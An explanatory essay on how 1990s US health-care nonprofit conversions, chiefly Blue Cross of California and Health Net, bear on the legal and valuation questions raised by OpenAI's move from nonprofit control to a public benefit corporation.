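# Health-care conversion foundations as a precedent for OpenAI's restructuring

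## Why a nonprofit's assets must stay charitable, and who enforces this

A health-care conversion foundation is a charity that holds the value of a nonprofit hospital, health system or insurer whose business has become for-profit. Dozens formed in the United States in the 1990s, when many nonprofit hospitals and insurers became for-profit and regulators in some states made them transfer their value to charity. The largest case was the insurer Blue Cross of California. Its conversion endowed two foundations with $3.3 billion, according to a 1996 article in The American Prospect by a regional co-director of Consumers Union, a consumer group that had campaigned on the case. From 2024 on, lawyers, foundations and campaigners presented these cases as the template for OpenAI, which began as a charity in 2015 and restructured in October 2025 with its nonprofit still nominally in control.

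A conversion is any change by which a nonprofit's business passes to a for-profit company, whether by sale, merger, transfer to a subsidiary or change of legal form. Charity law, which is much older than the hospital chains, forbids a nonprofit's directors to keep the proceeds. People therefore fight over whether a given deal is a conversion, what the business was worth, and who should receive and govern the money.

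### Nobody owns a charity

A nonprofit may charge for its services, run a surplus, pay its executives well and own buildings, patents and trademarks. It may not distribute its profits, and it has no shareholders to receive them. Some nonprofits, such as private clubs and trade associations, exist for their members. The ones that matter here are charities, which exist for the public. (California calls its charitable corporations "public benefit corporations". Delaware uses the same name for a kind of for-profit company, the PBC, and OpenAI's business became one of those in 2025.)

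Directors control a charity without owning it. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024), law professor Darryll Jones describes them as trustees, with legal duties toward the assets and no right to profit from them. Directors may dissolve a charity, but according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, they must then pass its assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. This rule became an issue when the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society dissolved with $95,243.54 in cash. In a case that reached the Supreme Court of California in 1953, the trial judge found that the society was a charity and was threatening to divert the money to its own members.

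Jones points out that what people call a conversion is a sale of some or all of a charity's assets, since a charity cannot, strictly speaking, turn into anything else. The proceeds take on the charitable status of the assets sold, so a conversion foundation holds the old hospital's property in another form.

The justification for keeping a nonprofit's assets charitable is that the public paid for much of what it has. The American Prospect article lists forgone taxes, tax-free bonds, donations and volunteers' time as public contributions. It adds that the federal HMO Act of 1973 gave grants only to nonprofit health maintenance organizations (HMOs), the prepaid health plans that later converted in large numbers. The article calls the public the "shareholder" of every nonprofit, and Jones calls taxpayers the real owners. The comparison explains why executives cannot keep the value for themselves,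 but it is misleading in another respect, because shareholders can agree to take their company into a new line of business and the public has no such power over a charity.

### Bound to one purpose, not to the public good

The charitable trust doctrine permanently binds a charity's assets to that charity's own stated purposes. The leading California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), concerned a college that taught osteopathy, a form of medicine that puts special weight on the muscles and skeleton and on manipulative therapy. In 1961 most of the college's trustees resolved to take "osteopathic" out of its name and seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued. The attorney general would not back them because, in his view, the change did not harm the public interest. Traynor's opinion called that test "clearly incorrect" and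 said a charitable trust is "not fulfilled merely by applying the assets in the public interest". Training ordinary doctors would also benefit the public, but donors had given money to train osteopaths. The ruling came at an early stage and took the three trustees' allegations as true, so it established the rule but did not decide what the college had actually done.

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), an appeals court applied the rule to a case much closer to a conversion. The nonprofit that ran Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles had leased the hospital to a company of hospital entrepreneurs for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. It planned to spend a large part of the rent on free clinics for the poor. Even assuming that the clinics were a desirable use of charitable money, the court held that the nonprofit could keep its assets only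 if it kept the hospital going. Its charter described a hospital, it had run one since 1927, and it had presented itself as one to donors and tax authorities. The court also refused to let it pay $200 a month to every nun over 70 in the order behind the hospital, including those who had never worked there.

So a charity that hands its business to a company, continues to exist and spends the income on other good works can still be in breach. Both charities had fairly narrow purposes, and this restriction is weaker when a charter is broad. But Kaus also looked beyond the charter to how the hospital had operated for four decades, which gives courts some basis for enforcement even when the wording is loose.

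A charity's purpose can fail, as when a disease disappears or a school runs out of pupils. If the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable, a court may redirect the assets to the closest purpose that will still work, under a doctrine called cy pres (from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible"). The court looks for a substitute only after someone has shown that the old purpose is no longer workable, so directors cannot use cy pres merely because they have come to prefer a different good cause.

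Conversion foundations follow this logic loosely. A charity that has sold its hospital can no longer run it, so regulators usually accept promoting the health of the same community as the closest available purpose. Grantmakers In Health (2021), an association of health funders, reports that federal law and most state laws require a purpose "similar" to the original one. Ferris and Graddy (2001), in *Health Philanthropy in California*, found that 85 percent of the conversion foundations they reviewed had articles of incorporation that set specific limits on their programs. But making grants is not running a hospital, just as running clinics was not in Queen of Angels, so a judge who applied that case strictly might have blocked many of these sales.

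### Who enforces the rule

The beneficiary of a private trust can sue a trustee who steals from it. A charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite group, and as Traynor explained in Holt, usually no one is willing and able to sue for them. The state attorney general therefore acts for the public. Traynor let the three trustees sue as well, partly because an attorney general may never learn of a breach or may be too busy to pursue it.

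In the 1990s, different officials reviewed conversions depending on the industry. Attorneys general oversaw hospitals and nursing homes in most states, and insurance commissioners oversaw insurers and HMOs. In California, the corporations commissioner oversaw HMOs and dealt with Blue Cross. According to the American Prospect article, these agencies typically lacked the staff and experience for such deals. Maryland's insurance commissioner had not planned public hearings on the conversion of the state's Blue Cross plan until the Baltimore Sun drew attention to it.

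Legislatures responded with conversion statutes. Isenberg's *Monitoring Conversions Of Non-Profit Health Plans and Hospitals to For-Profit Status* cites a 1998 survey of the hospital laws in 14 states. All 14 required the nonprofit to notify the state and 12 required a public hearing, but only 10 required a state agency or the attorney general to approve the deal.

California has both a notice law and an approval law. The notice law, section 5913 of the *Corporations Code*, applies to charities generally. The approval law, in sections 5914 to 5926, applies to nonprofits that operate or control a health facility.

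| | Section 5913: charities generally | Section 5914 and following: health facilities |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Disposing of all or substantially all assets | Disposing of a material amount of assets to a for-profit, or transferring control of them |
| What the charity must do | Give written notice 20 days ahead | Give written notice and obtain written consent |
| Time for a decision | None set | 90 days, with a possible 45 more |
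| Public meeting | Not required | At least one, in the facility's county |
| Test of the price | None stated | Whether the deal is at fair market value |
| Out-of-state nonprofits | Not mentioned | Expressly covered |

Both rules exempt transactions in the ordinary course of business, and the attorney general can waive either. A hospital sale needs his consent. He must consider whether the proceeds will go to a use consistent with the original trust, and he can attach conditions, enforce them in court and bill the nonprofit for his experts. Under section 5913, by contrast, the nonprofit only has to notify him of the deal, and if he objects he must find grounds to challenge it.

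The Blue Cross conversion, the most famous precedent, depended on older, vaguer law and a commissioner who was willing to use it. California enacted its health-facility law in 1996, but the law took effect in January 1997, after the state had approved the conversion. Blue Cross was also a health plan, not a hospital. A separate 1995 law on HMO conversions was modeled on the final Blue Cross deal.

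### The size of the wave

The number of nonprofit hospitals merging with or selling to for-profit businesses rose from 18 in 1993 to 176 in 1994, according to an article in The American Prospect. In June 1994 the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association voted to let its member plans become for-profit. For-profit companies' share of the California HMO market rose from 16 percent in 1980 to 65 percent in 1994. The nonprofits typically argued that they needed investors' capital to grow. The article casts doubt on this, noting that most analysts thought hospitals had already expanded too much.

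These foundations grew in number and wealth as more nonprofits converted. Isenberg counted 81 in December 1996, with $9.3 billion. By 2001, Ferris and Graddy put the national total at $13 billion, more than half of it in California. *Health legacy foundations* (2014), a census in the journal *Health Affairs*, found 306 foundations with $26.2 billion in 2010, and Grantmakers In Health found 303 in 2021, with almost $40 billion based on 2018 filings. Different people compiled the last two counts, so the drop from 306 to 303 is not evidence of a decline. Both counts also include foundations formed when one nonprofit sold to or merged with another, so they overstate the number created by for-profit conversions. The median foundation in the 2021 count held $54.1 million, while the California Endowment, one of the two that came out of Blue Cross, held $3.8 billion.

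In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, about four times the combined assets of all those foundations, though that figure covers the whole business, not just the charity's share.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), an advocacy document that a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general, quotes the founding certificate. It stated that OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to "seek to open source" it "when applicable". It also declared the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes. In 2020 OpenAI removed the open-source clause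 and changed the purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, benefits all of humanity. The petitioners rely on Holt and Queen of Angels to argue that the original purpose still binds whatever the charity acquired before 2020. They may be right about the principle, but a promise to seek to open-source technology "when applicable" is a much weaker commitment than running a hospital.

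In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff and work there. Like the hospitals, it said it needed capital. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. Microsoft later invested $13 billion. Citing press reports, the petitioners estimated that the nonprofit would receive 2 percent of profits until Microsoft had received about $92 billion. The charity therefore held control of the company and a distant claim on very large profits. Its control proved weak in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive but soon reinstated him under pressure from staff and Microsoft.

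The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its internal affairs. The charity has its headquarters in California and has been on that state's register of charities since 2017. California's supervision statute covers any out-of-state charity that does business or holds property in the state. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies argue that California has the stronger interest because OpenAI built up its assets there. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, reported that outside observers expected scrutiny from both states and the IRS.

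California's attorney general could not veto OpenAI's restructuring as he can a hospital sale. Sections 5914 and 5920 require a nonprofit to get his consent only if it operates or controls a health facility or a facility that provides similar care, and OpenAI has no such facility. He could still use his general power to investigate charities and sue, and he was perhaps entitled to 20 days' notice under section 5913. The petitioners say OpenAI owed the state such a notice for the 2019 transfer.

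## What counts as a conversion: Blue Cross of California and OpenAI

OpenAI's lawyers argued in 2025 that the company was not converting, because its nonprofit would survive and keep control. Blue Cross of California had made much the same argument in 1992. The state accepted that argument at first but later reversed its position, and the insurer eventually gave away everything its nonprofit owned.

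### The restructuring of 1992

Blue Cross of California nearly failed in the late 1980s. By 1991 it was earning $159.7 million a year, and its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, wanted to raise money on the stock market. According to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, he did not turn the whole insurer into a for-profit company partly because the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association then let only nonprofits hold the main license for the Blue Cross name.

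In August 1992 Blue Cross therefore asked the California Department of Corporations to approve a more limited restructuring. It would put its most profitable operations, including its HMO, into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sell a minority of the subsidiary's shares to the public. The nonprofit would keep its traditional insurance business, 80 percent of WellPoint's stock and 97.5 percent of the votes.

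Blue Cross planned to move about 90 percent of the nonprofit's assets, according to The American Prospect. It called the plan a "restructuring" and argued that California's conversion rules applied only when an entire nonprofit became a for-profit business, whereas this nonprofit would continue to exist as majority owner. The department approved the plan in December 1992 (January 1993, according to the company history) and required no transfer to charity. The share sale in late January 1993 raised $517 million.

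Blue Cross had a reasonable argument that it had not converted, because the charity still held the stock and cash it had received for its operations. Consumers Union and the California Medical Association objected that a tax-exempt charity had become mainly a holding company for an investor-owned insurer, WellPoint. They also pointed out that the charity's executives sat on WellPoint's board and stood to gain from stock options.

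### From $100 million to the whole company

State legislators reacted first, in April 1993, with a bill that would have charged Blue Cross retroactively. They dropped it that summer in return for a pledge of donations. Gary Mendoza, who became corporations commissioner in August, asked Blue Cross how it planned to meet its charitable obligations. He found its answers inadequate, and Blue Cross increased its offers.

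| Date | Offer, demand or event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1993 | Blue Cross agrees to give charities $5 million a year for 20 years |
| April 1994 | Mendoza demands at least $100 million for charity that year, plus 40 percent of Blue Cross's WellPoint stock for a new foundation |
| Spring 1994 | Blue Cross counters with $125 million and 12 million shares, about 12 percent of WellPoint |
| May 1994 | Blue Cross pledges 22.5 percent of its WellPoint stake to a foundation, then $100 million to health charities within the year |
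| September 1994 | Blue Cross offers all of the nonprofit's assets |
| September 1995 | Mendoza approves a charitable plan worth about $3.2 billion, tied to a merger |
| December 1995 | The merger collapses |
| May 1996 | Blue Cross becomes a for-profit company and endows two foundations |

Blue Cross promised $100 million twice, in 1993 and in May 1994. *Stinging the Blues*, an article in the magazine Governing, and *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey by the advocacy group Community Catalyst, say that it opened with an offer of $100 million, as later accounts usually do. *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994), in the Los Angeles Times, described the 1993 pledge as $100 million spread over 20 years and the 1994 donation as an additional $100 million payable that year. The company history describes the 1993 pledge as a lump sum plus $5 million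 a year, but the newspaper's report dates from the time and The American Prospect agrees with it. On the newspaper's terms, the 1993 pledge came to $5 million a year for 20 years, which at a discount rate of 7 percent was worth about $53 million in 1993, a tenth of what the share sale had just raised.

Blue Cross told Mendoza that no statute entitled him to the stock. He replied in a letter of May 6, 1994, that his department had begun preparing an enforcement action in case it needed one. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state's position was that Blue Cross, because it remained tax-exempt, owed Californians the total value of its assets, including the 80 percent stake. On this view, the obligation existed because the nonprofit had survived, since the stock still belonged to a charity and had to be used for charitable work.

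The dispute might have gone to court, but the national association dropped its nonprofit-only rule in mid-1994. Blue Cross could now become a for-profit company and keep its name, and in September it offered to convert and give all the nonprofit's assets to charity. Mendoza spent another year arguing over the price and who would govern the money. He approved the plan in September 1995 as part of WellPoint's merger with a rival, Health Systems International. The two chief executives then fell out over who would run the merged company, and the deal collapsed on December 14. The newspaper report *Health Giants' Deal Off* quotes Mendoza as saying that without the merger Blue Cross's responsibilities "will remain unmet". He asked for a new proposal.

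Blue Cross of California and WellPoint filed a plan in February 1996 for what they called a recapitalization, the word OpenAI later chose. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *MIA Report Regarding the Conversion and Acquisition of CareFirst* (2003) describes how it worked. WellPoint paid its shareholders $10 a share. Blue Cross received $800 million on its 80 million shares and gave that money to a new foundation, the California Endowment. Blue Cross's shares were then exchanged at a rate of three old shares for two new ones, and the resulting 53.36 million shares in the new company went to a second new foundation, the California HealthCare Foundation. That foundation also received $235 million for the remaining insurance business and the Blue Cross name. Blue Cross then became a for-profit corporation and merged with WellPoint. The deal closed on May 20, 1996.

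Governing and Community Catalyst both put the total at about $3.2 billion. Other figures range from $3 billion, in the Los Angeles Times article *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger*, to $3.3 billion, in The American Prospect. The higher figure matches the one in the abandoned merger plan. The figures vary because only about $1 billion was cash and most of the rest was stock.

While Blue Cross insisted that it was not converting, the most Mendoza is known to have formally demanded was 40 percent of its stock and $100 million. Blue Cross offered its full value only after it had decided to become a for-profit company after all. People who cite this case against OpenAI tend to leave out this sequence. The state argued that the full value was due either way, but no California court ruled on that.

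### Missouri, Maryland and Georgia

A Missouri court did rule on a very similar plan. In 1994 Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri, with the approval of the state's insurance department, moved about 80 percent of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, RightCHOICE Managed Care, and sold a minority of the shares to the public. Nearly a year later, according to Lewis Rice, a law firm that represented the company, the department argued for the first time that the reorganization had broken state law. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *150 Million Fund Planned for Missouri* that officials now said the reorganization amounted to a for-profit conversion and the insurer had to compensate the public for years of tax exemption.

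Blue Cross sued in May 1996 to block enforcement, and the state countersued. Judge Thomas Brown ruled largely for the insurer in September but reversed much of his decision on December 30. According to *Court ruling against Missouri Blues hailed as warning to non-profits* (1997), he held that Blue Cross had abused its nonprofit status by moving the business, and that the state could seek to dissolve the company or take its assets for public benefit. Missouri Digital News reported that this was the first dispute of its kind that a court had decided.

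The Missouri ruling has limited authority because the same trial judge reached opposite conclusions within four months. The parties settled after the appeal reached the Missouri Supreme Court. Under the settlement, a new health foundation was to receive 15 million RightCHOICE shares, worth at least $150 million at the time and later about $400 million.

Maryland's regulator blocked a similar plan. In October 1994 the state's Blue Cross plan proposed to move its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary and sell up to 35 percent of the stock, with a possible further 40 percent later, which could have left the nonprofit with a quarter. Commissioner Dwight Bartlett refused in January 1995 because, as the Maryland Insurance Administration quotes him, profit-making activities would be "so substantial" that the insurer would "lose its character as a nonprofit health services plan". He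 treated the proposal as a conversion in effect and told the company to use the conversion procedure if it wanted that result. Maryland later wrote this approach into law. For health nonprofits, its statute covers any transfer of ownership, control or governance of a significant part of the business to a for-profit company, and it lists a public offering of stock separately.

A 1995 Georgia law let the state's Blue Cross plan become a for-profit company with no obligation to use its assets for public benefit, according to Consumer Reports (2013). The insurance commissioner approved a distribution of stock to policyholders, and no foundation received anything. Nine consumer groups sued, and the plan settled by paying a new foundation about $80 million according to Consumer Reports, or $70 million according to Governing. The settlement was roughly a tenth of the $700 million that WellPoint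 paid for the company in 2001, and it left open whether the charitable trust doctrine would have overridden the statute.

Officials in California, Missouri and Maryland eventually considered where each nonprofit's business had gone, not just whether the nonprofit still existed. California and Missouri officials did so only after approving the deals, and in California it took a new commissioner.

### OpenAI's plan, the petition and the retreat

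On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and do its own charitable work, but it would no longer direct the company. This proposal came closer than OpenAI's others to a classic conversion, in which the charity gives up the business and is left with money.

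On April 9, 2025, the San Francisco Foundation and some 60 other signatories sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a petition that opened with the health-care conversions of the 1990s. They asked him to add forensic accounting to the investigation he had already begun, and then to sue. They wanted a court to halt the restructuring until someone had accounted for every asset the charity had received or developed. They also wanted any valuation to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and to come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk and other investors had bid for the charity's assets that February. They asked that all of those assets then go to new or existing charities fully independent of OpenAI.

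That last demand went further than the Blue Cross settlement, which had taken the value of the business but let its managers keep running it. The petitioners argued that OpenAI's board had shown in November 2023 that it could not control the company, so OpenAI's assets were not safe where they were. They also accepted that the 2019 transfer to the capped-profit company had been "technically acceptable", because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company.

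Two of the signatories ran conversion foundations. Brenda Solorzano headed the California Endowment, and Richard Tate headed the California Wellness Foundation, which was created through the conversion of the HMO Health Net. But former executives of the California Endowment were also advising OpenAI. Robert Ross, a former chief executive, sat on OpenAI's commission on the nonprofit's future charitable work, and Daniel Zingale, a former senior vice president, was the commission's convener.

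On May 5, 26 days after the petition, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It is hard to say how much the petition contributed, since both offices were already involved. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would exchange its claim on profits above the investors' caps for ordinary shares. The restructuring that closed in October 2025 followed this plan. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a minority of the shares in OpenAI Group PBC and special rights to control it.

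### Does OpenAI's reply hold up?

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petitioners on May 15 in a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were right that many of the demands addressed a plan OpenAI had dropped. In footnote 22, they argue that the health-care analogy "misses the mark" because OpenAI was not planning to convert the nonprofit. They also argue that the 1990s actions "relied on affirmative statutory provisions that are inapplicable here", citing section 5914, the California law on health facilities.

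Blue Cross's history weakens the first point. Its nonprofit also survived, kept control of the company and denied that it was converting, but the state later sought the assets anyway. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI's existing for-profit subsidiary "will be converted" into a PBC. The disagreement is therefore partly about which entity has to convert, and Blue Cross lost that argument with its regulator.

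OpenAI's 2019 reorganization matters more here than the 2025 one because it moved OpenAI's staff and work into a for-profit subsidiary, as Blue Cross had moved its business into WellPoint in 1993. If transferring a nonprofit's business to a subsidiary counts as a conversion, OpenAI's took place in 2019, and the 2025 deal only changed the ownership of a business that had already moved. The lawyers defend the terms of the 2019 transfer, saying that the nonprofit received a capped stake at fair market value, set by an independent valuation, as well as its claim on the remaining profits. They also say that OpenAI reported the change to the attorney general, but the document they cite is an annual registration report from November 2020, about 20 months later.

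The second point is wrong because the Blue Cross deal, the largest of the 1990s actions, could not have rested on section 5914. The bill behind that section became law on September 30, 1996, according to Open States, a database of legislation, four months after the deal closed. Its author was Phil Isenberg, the legislator who had negotiated the $5 million a year in 1993.

OpenAI's argument could be made stronger by correcting an error in the petitioners' account. They credited the 1990s results to the attorney general, but it was Mendoza who pressed Blue Cross. The insurer needed his department's approval for its restructuring, merger and recapitalization, so he could get concessions by withholding it. Bonta had no such veto over OpenAI and would have had to sue under the charitable trust doctrine and win.

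That doctrine applies whether or not a transaction is called a "conversion". The nonprofit in Queen of Angels lost even though it had survived and still owned its hospital. OpenAI's lawyers said the petition's precedents bore "no resemblance" to OpenAI's situation, but the three they discussed involved fraudulent fundraising or charities that allegedly passed assets to their own members. They did not mention Queen of Angels, which is much harder to distinguish.

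Their stronger defense, elsewhere in the letter, is that the charity's main assets are its interests in the for-profit company, and that it has never diverted these to private use. They compare the arrangement to Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the general idea that a charity may pursue its mission through a business. But it has little bearing on OpenAI's particular arrangement, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright and has no outside investors to satisfy.

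### Majority stock and special rights

OpenAI's nonprofit differs from Blue Cross in how it controls its company. Blue Cross owned 80 percent of WellPoint, which gave it both voting control and most of the gains. The OpenAI Foundation owns a minority of the shares, so most of any increase in value goes to others, and its control comes from separate rights. Under the plan OpenAI described in May 2025, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It could also block a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

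In its ownership, OpenAI looks more like a conversion than Blue Cross of California did in 1993. It most closely resembles the Maryland plan, under which the nonprofit might have kept only a quarter of the stock. Maryland's regulator blocked that plan.

OpenAI has a stronger case than Blue Cross did when it comes to charitable purpose. Mendoza objected that Blue Cross did very little for charity with its control of WellPoint, a valuable company, not that it had lost that control. Money for a foundation could fix that problem. OpenAI's stated purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a charity with that purpose can plausibly claim that directing a leading AI developer is its charitable work. This is a more serious reason to set the precedent aside than either point in footnote 22, but it holds only if the nonprofit uses its control for that purpose, even when investors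 would prefer something else.

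## How fair value was set, and how it was missed

California required an HMO that became for-profit to give its fair market value to charity. Fair market value is the price that an informed, willing buyer and seller would agree on when neither controls the other. A nonprofit has no shares, so no stock market sets that price. In the 1980s the state accepted valuations that soon looked far too low. Charity got much better terms from the HMO Health Net in 1992, shortly before the dispute over Blue Cross's $3.2 billion began.

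### Four ways to price a nonprofit

The crudest way to value a nonprofit is to subtract what it owes from what it owns. According to The American Prospect, some regulators counted only tangible property. That approach works badly for an HMO, whose most valuable assets may be its name, its subscriber lists and its contracts with doctors and hospitals. Some valuations also omitted the trademark, so the new company got it for nothing.

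Appraisers of hospitals more often started from earnings. GAO, the investigative agency of Congress, studied 14 conversions in *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997) and found that bankers commonly multiplied a year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization by six. *Is the Selling Price Too Low?* (1998), a Consumers Union guide for community groups, reported that the big hospital chains typically tried to pay five times earnings for a nonprofit, while the stock market valued the chains themselves at eight to ten times earnings. A chain could therefore buy a hospital earning $20 million for $100 million and see investors value it at $160 million or more.

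A more elaborate version forecasts each future year's cash flow and discounts it to the present, so the result depends on the forecast and the discount rate. The lawyer Eric Tower, in *Directors' Duty to Obtain a Fair Price* (1997), pointed out that competent appraisers can reach quite different figures for the same hospital. He also cited scholars who suspect that appraisers favor the managers who hire them.

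Competing bids are better evidence because bidders risk their own money. But only about half of GAO's 14 hospitals received more than one bid, and boards did not always take the highest. The Retreat Hospital in Virginia turned down an extra $3 million because it thought the higher bidder would do less to fix the hospital's weaknesses. Eight hospitals disclosed an appraisal, and seven of those sold for more than the top of the appraisers' range. Two reviewers of GAO's draft warned against reading much into this, since the appraisals might have been low. GAO did not try to determine whether the prices were fair.

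The last method is to look at the stock price once the company has gone public. That price reflects how investors see the company's name, contracts and prospects that day. But the price of an ordinary share doesn't include the value of control. Someone who buys enough stock to direct a company will often pay more per share, and the extra is called the control premium.

### The HMOs of the 1980s

Consumers Union's guide includes figures, originally from The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for four HMOs that converted in the mid-1980s.

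| HMO | Amount paid to charity | Value one or two years later | Value in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45.3 million (1985) | $2.19 billion |
| Family Health Plan | $38.5 million (1984) | $135.6 million (1986) | $1.71 billion |
| Foundation Health | $78 million (1984) | $302.5 million (1985) | $1.87 billion |
| Inland Health Care | $663,000 (1985) | $37.5 million (1986) | Not available |

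The 1994 values, which campaigners liked to quote, prove little about the price in 1984, because the companies had a decade to grow. The middle column is better evidence. It shows that the four charities together received less than a quarter of what the businesses were worth a year or two later. Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation, since a company that sells new shares gains value from the cash it raises. But it is hard to believe that any innocent explanation accounts for PacifiCare becoming 126 times more valuable within a year.

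Officials sometimes objected. California's attorney general went to court over Family Health Plan's price, but the conversion still went through. Some plans converted or were sold without any real appraisal. Virginia's Blue Cross plan obtained a law that let it convert for $175 million, which the state used to cover a shortfall in its education budget. According to Governing, Nevada's regulators never valued their state's plan before Colorado's plan bought it in 1996, and Nevada received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

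### Health Net

Health Net was California's second-largest HMO, with about 840,000 members. In March 1991 its managers asked the Department of Corporations to let them convert it to a for-profit company and buy it in the same deal. Ernst & Young had valued it at $108 million under the department's guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, though The American Prospect gives $104 million. A new charity would get $15 million in cash and the rest over 15 years, out of Health Net's own revenue. The 32 managers would put in a total of $1.5 million and own the company.

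Health Net had earned $42.6 million in 1990, the year before, so the price was about two and a half times that. It had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988, which justified some discount. But six times its 1990 earnings, using the hospital bankers' rule of thumb, would still have been more than $250 million.

Once the plan became public, other buyers came forward. The insurer Pacific Mutual offered $135 million, the investor group Shamrock $200 million, the hospital operator Humana $225 million and the smaller HMO company Qual-Med $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer*. Blue Cross of California proposed a merger with no cash.

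Members of the buyout group dominated Health Net's board, which preferred the managers' offer. Its chairman, Roger Greaves, who led the buyout, said the board feared that Pacific Mutual and Shamrock would interfere with its work on preventive care. The Los Angeles Times' *Directors of Health Net Shun 2 Offers* (1991) noted that Health Net had no shareholders, to whom a bidder for a public company could have appealed. The department said it could not make the board consider a higher bid. It could refuse to approve the conversion, though it had approved 28 others before a new commissioner, Thomas Sayles, arrived in June. By November Health Net had raised its estimate only to $127 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Chief Tackles New Job, HMO Buyout Plan* (1991).

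None of the outside bidders won, but their offers made the managers' figure impossible to defend. In the final 1992 deal, the new California Wellness Foundation received $300 million, which matched the highest bid, plus 80 percent of the company's stock. The American Prospect put the total value at $800 million to $900 million by 1996, eight or nine times the original offer. The foundation still has about $1 billion, according to its *Our Story*.

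Thirty-three executives did far better in proportion. They bought the other 20 percent for $1.5 million, and by April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million. Their purchase price valued all of Health Net's stock at $7.5 million. Foundation staff later wrote for Grantmakers In Health that the charity's deal was initially worth about $350 million. If the $50 million above the cash payment was for the charity's stock, the executives' shares were worth about $12 million when they paid $1.5 million for them. On that assumption, even the settlement that advocates held up as a model sold a fifth of the company too cheaply.

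### What stock protects against

The charity did well despite that because it held most of the stock. Suppose an appraiser values a business at $300 million and it turns out to be worth $900 million. A charity that took $300 million in cash would lose $600 million. On Health Net's terms, the company itself would pay the charity the $300 million, which would leave the company worth $600 million, and the charity would own 80 percent of it. The charity would then have $780 million, so the appraiser's mistake would cost it $120 million.

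For this reason, Consumers Union recommended partial payment in stock whenever the new company planned to issue shares, as insurers usually did and hospitals did not. According to Relias Media's *Who's minding the store?*, Colorado's Blue Cross plan went further by defining its fair market value as everything investors paid in its initial public offering, all of which was to go to a foundation.

But taking stock makes the charity's endowment depend on a single company. The shares can fall, and a foundation that needs to sell a large block may push the price down. Taking stock also doesn't correct a mistake about the charity's percentage. If Health Net's foundation had been entitled to 90 percent of the stock, no rise in the share price would have made up for receiving 80. OpenAI's nonprofit has this problem, because it took its payment entirely in stock and rights to stock, and the main uncertainty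 was how large its share should be.

### Pricing the OpenAI nonprofit's claim

*Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* (2024), by the law professors Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui, lists three things OpenAI's nonprofit should be paid for: its existing ownership share, its control, and its right to future profits above the investors' caps. The paper reports that investment bankers typically value control at 20 to 40 percent of a company. At OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, control alone would have been worth $31 billion to $63 billion.

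They thought the nonprofit's claim on profits might be the hardest part to value. If investors had put in $10 billion and could each earn 100 times their money, OpenAI would have to make $1 trillion before the nonprofit got a share. This probably overstates the amount, since the 100-fold cap applied to the first investors. Microsoft's cap, given as $92 billion in the San Francisco Foundation's petition, was only about seven times its investment.

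Whatever the hurdle, the claim would pay little in most outcomes and an enormous amount in a few. If the caps were $1 trillion and OpenAI had a one-in-20 chance of eventually paying out $10 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth $450 billion, before any discount for the wait. If the chance were one in 100, it would be worth $90 billion. A multiple of current earnings can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and there were no comparable sales.

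There was also a dispute over whether to value an organization with or without its nonprofit restrictions. Investors had set the $157 billion price on the condition that OpenAI escape nonprofit control, according to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, a blog post based on an outside expert's account. The company was presumably worth less under nonprofit control, and the post concluded that a fair price lay between the two values, so that both sides gained. Consumer advocates in the 1990s took a harder line. The American Prospect article argued that appraisers should value a converting nonprofit as a business, regardless of its worth as a charity, which would credit the charity with the gain from lifting its restrictions. By that standard, the roughly $40 billion that OpenAI was reportedly considering in early 2025 looks low.

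### The Musk bid

OpenAI's board rejected the Musk group's $97.4 billion bid of February 2025 and said the company was not for sale. The petitioners treated the figure as a minimum valuation, much as critics of Health Net had done with the outside bids in 1991.

Musk was a competitor who was already suing OpenAI, and Astral Codex Ten repeated a rumor that he expected a refusal and mainly wanted to make a lower price harder to justify. That is a reason to doubt his motives, but a rival's bid can still be useful evidence, and most of Health Net's bidders were also rivals.

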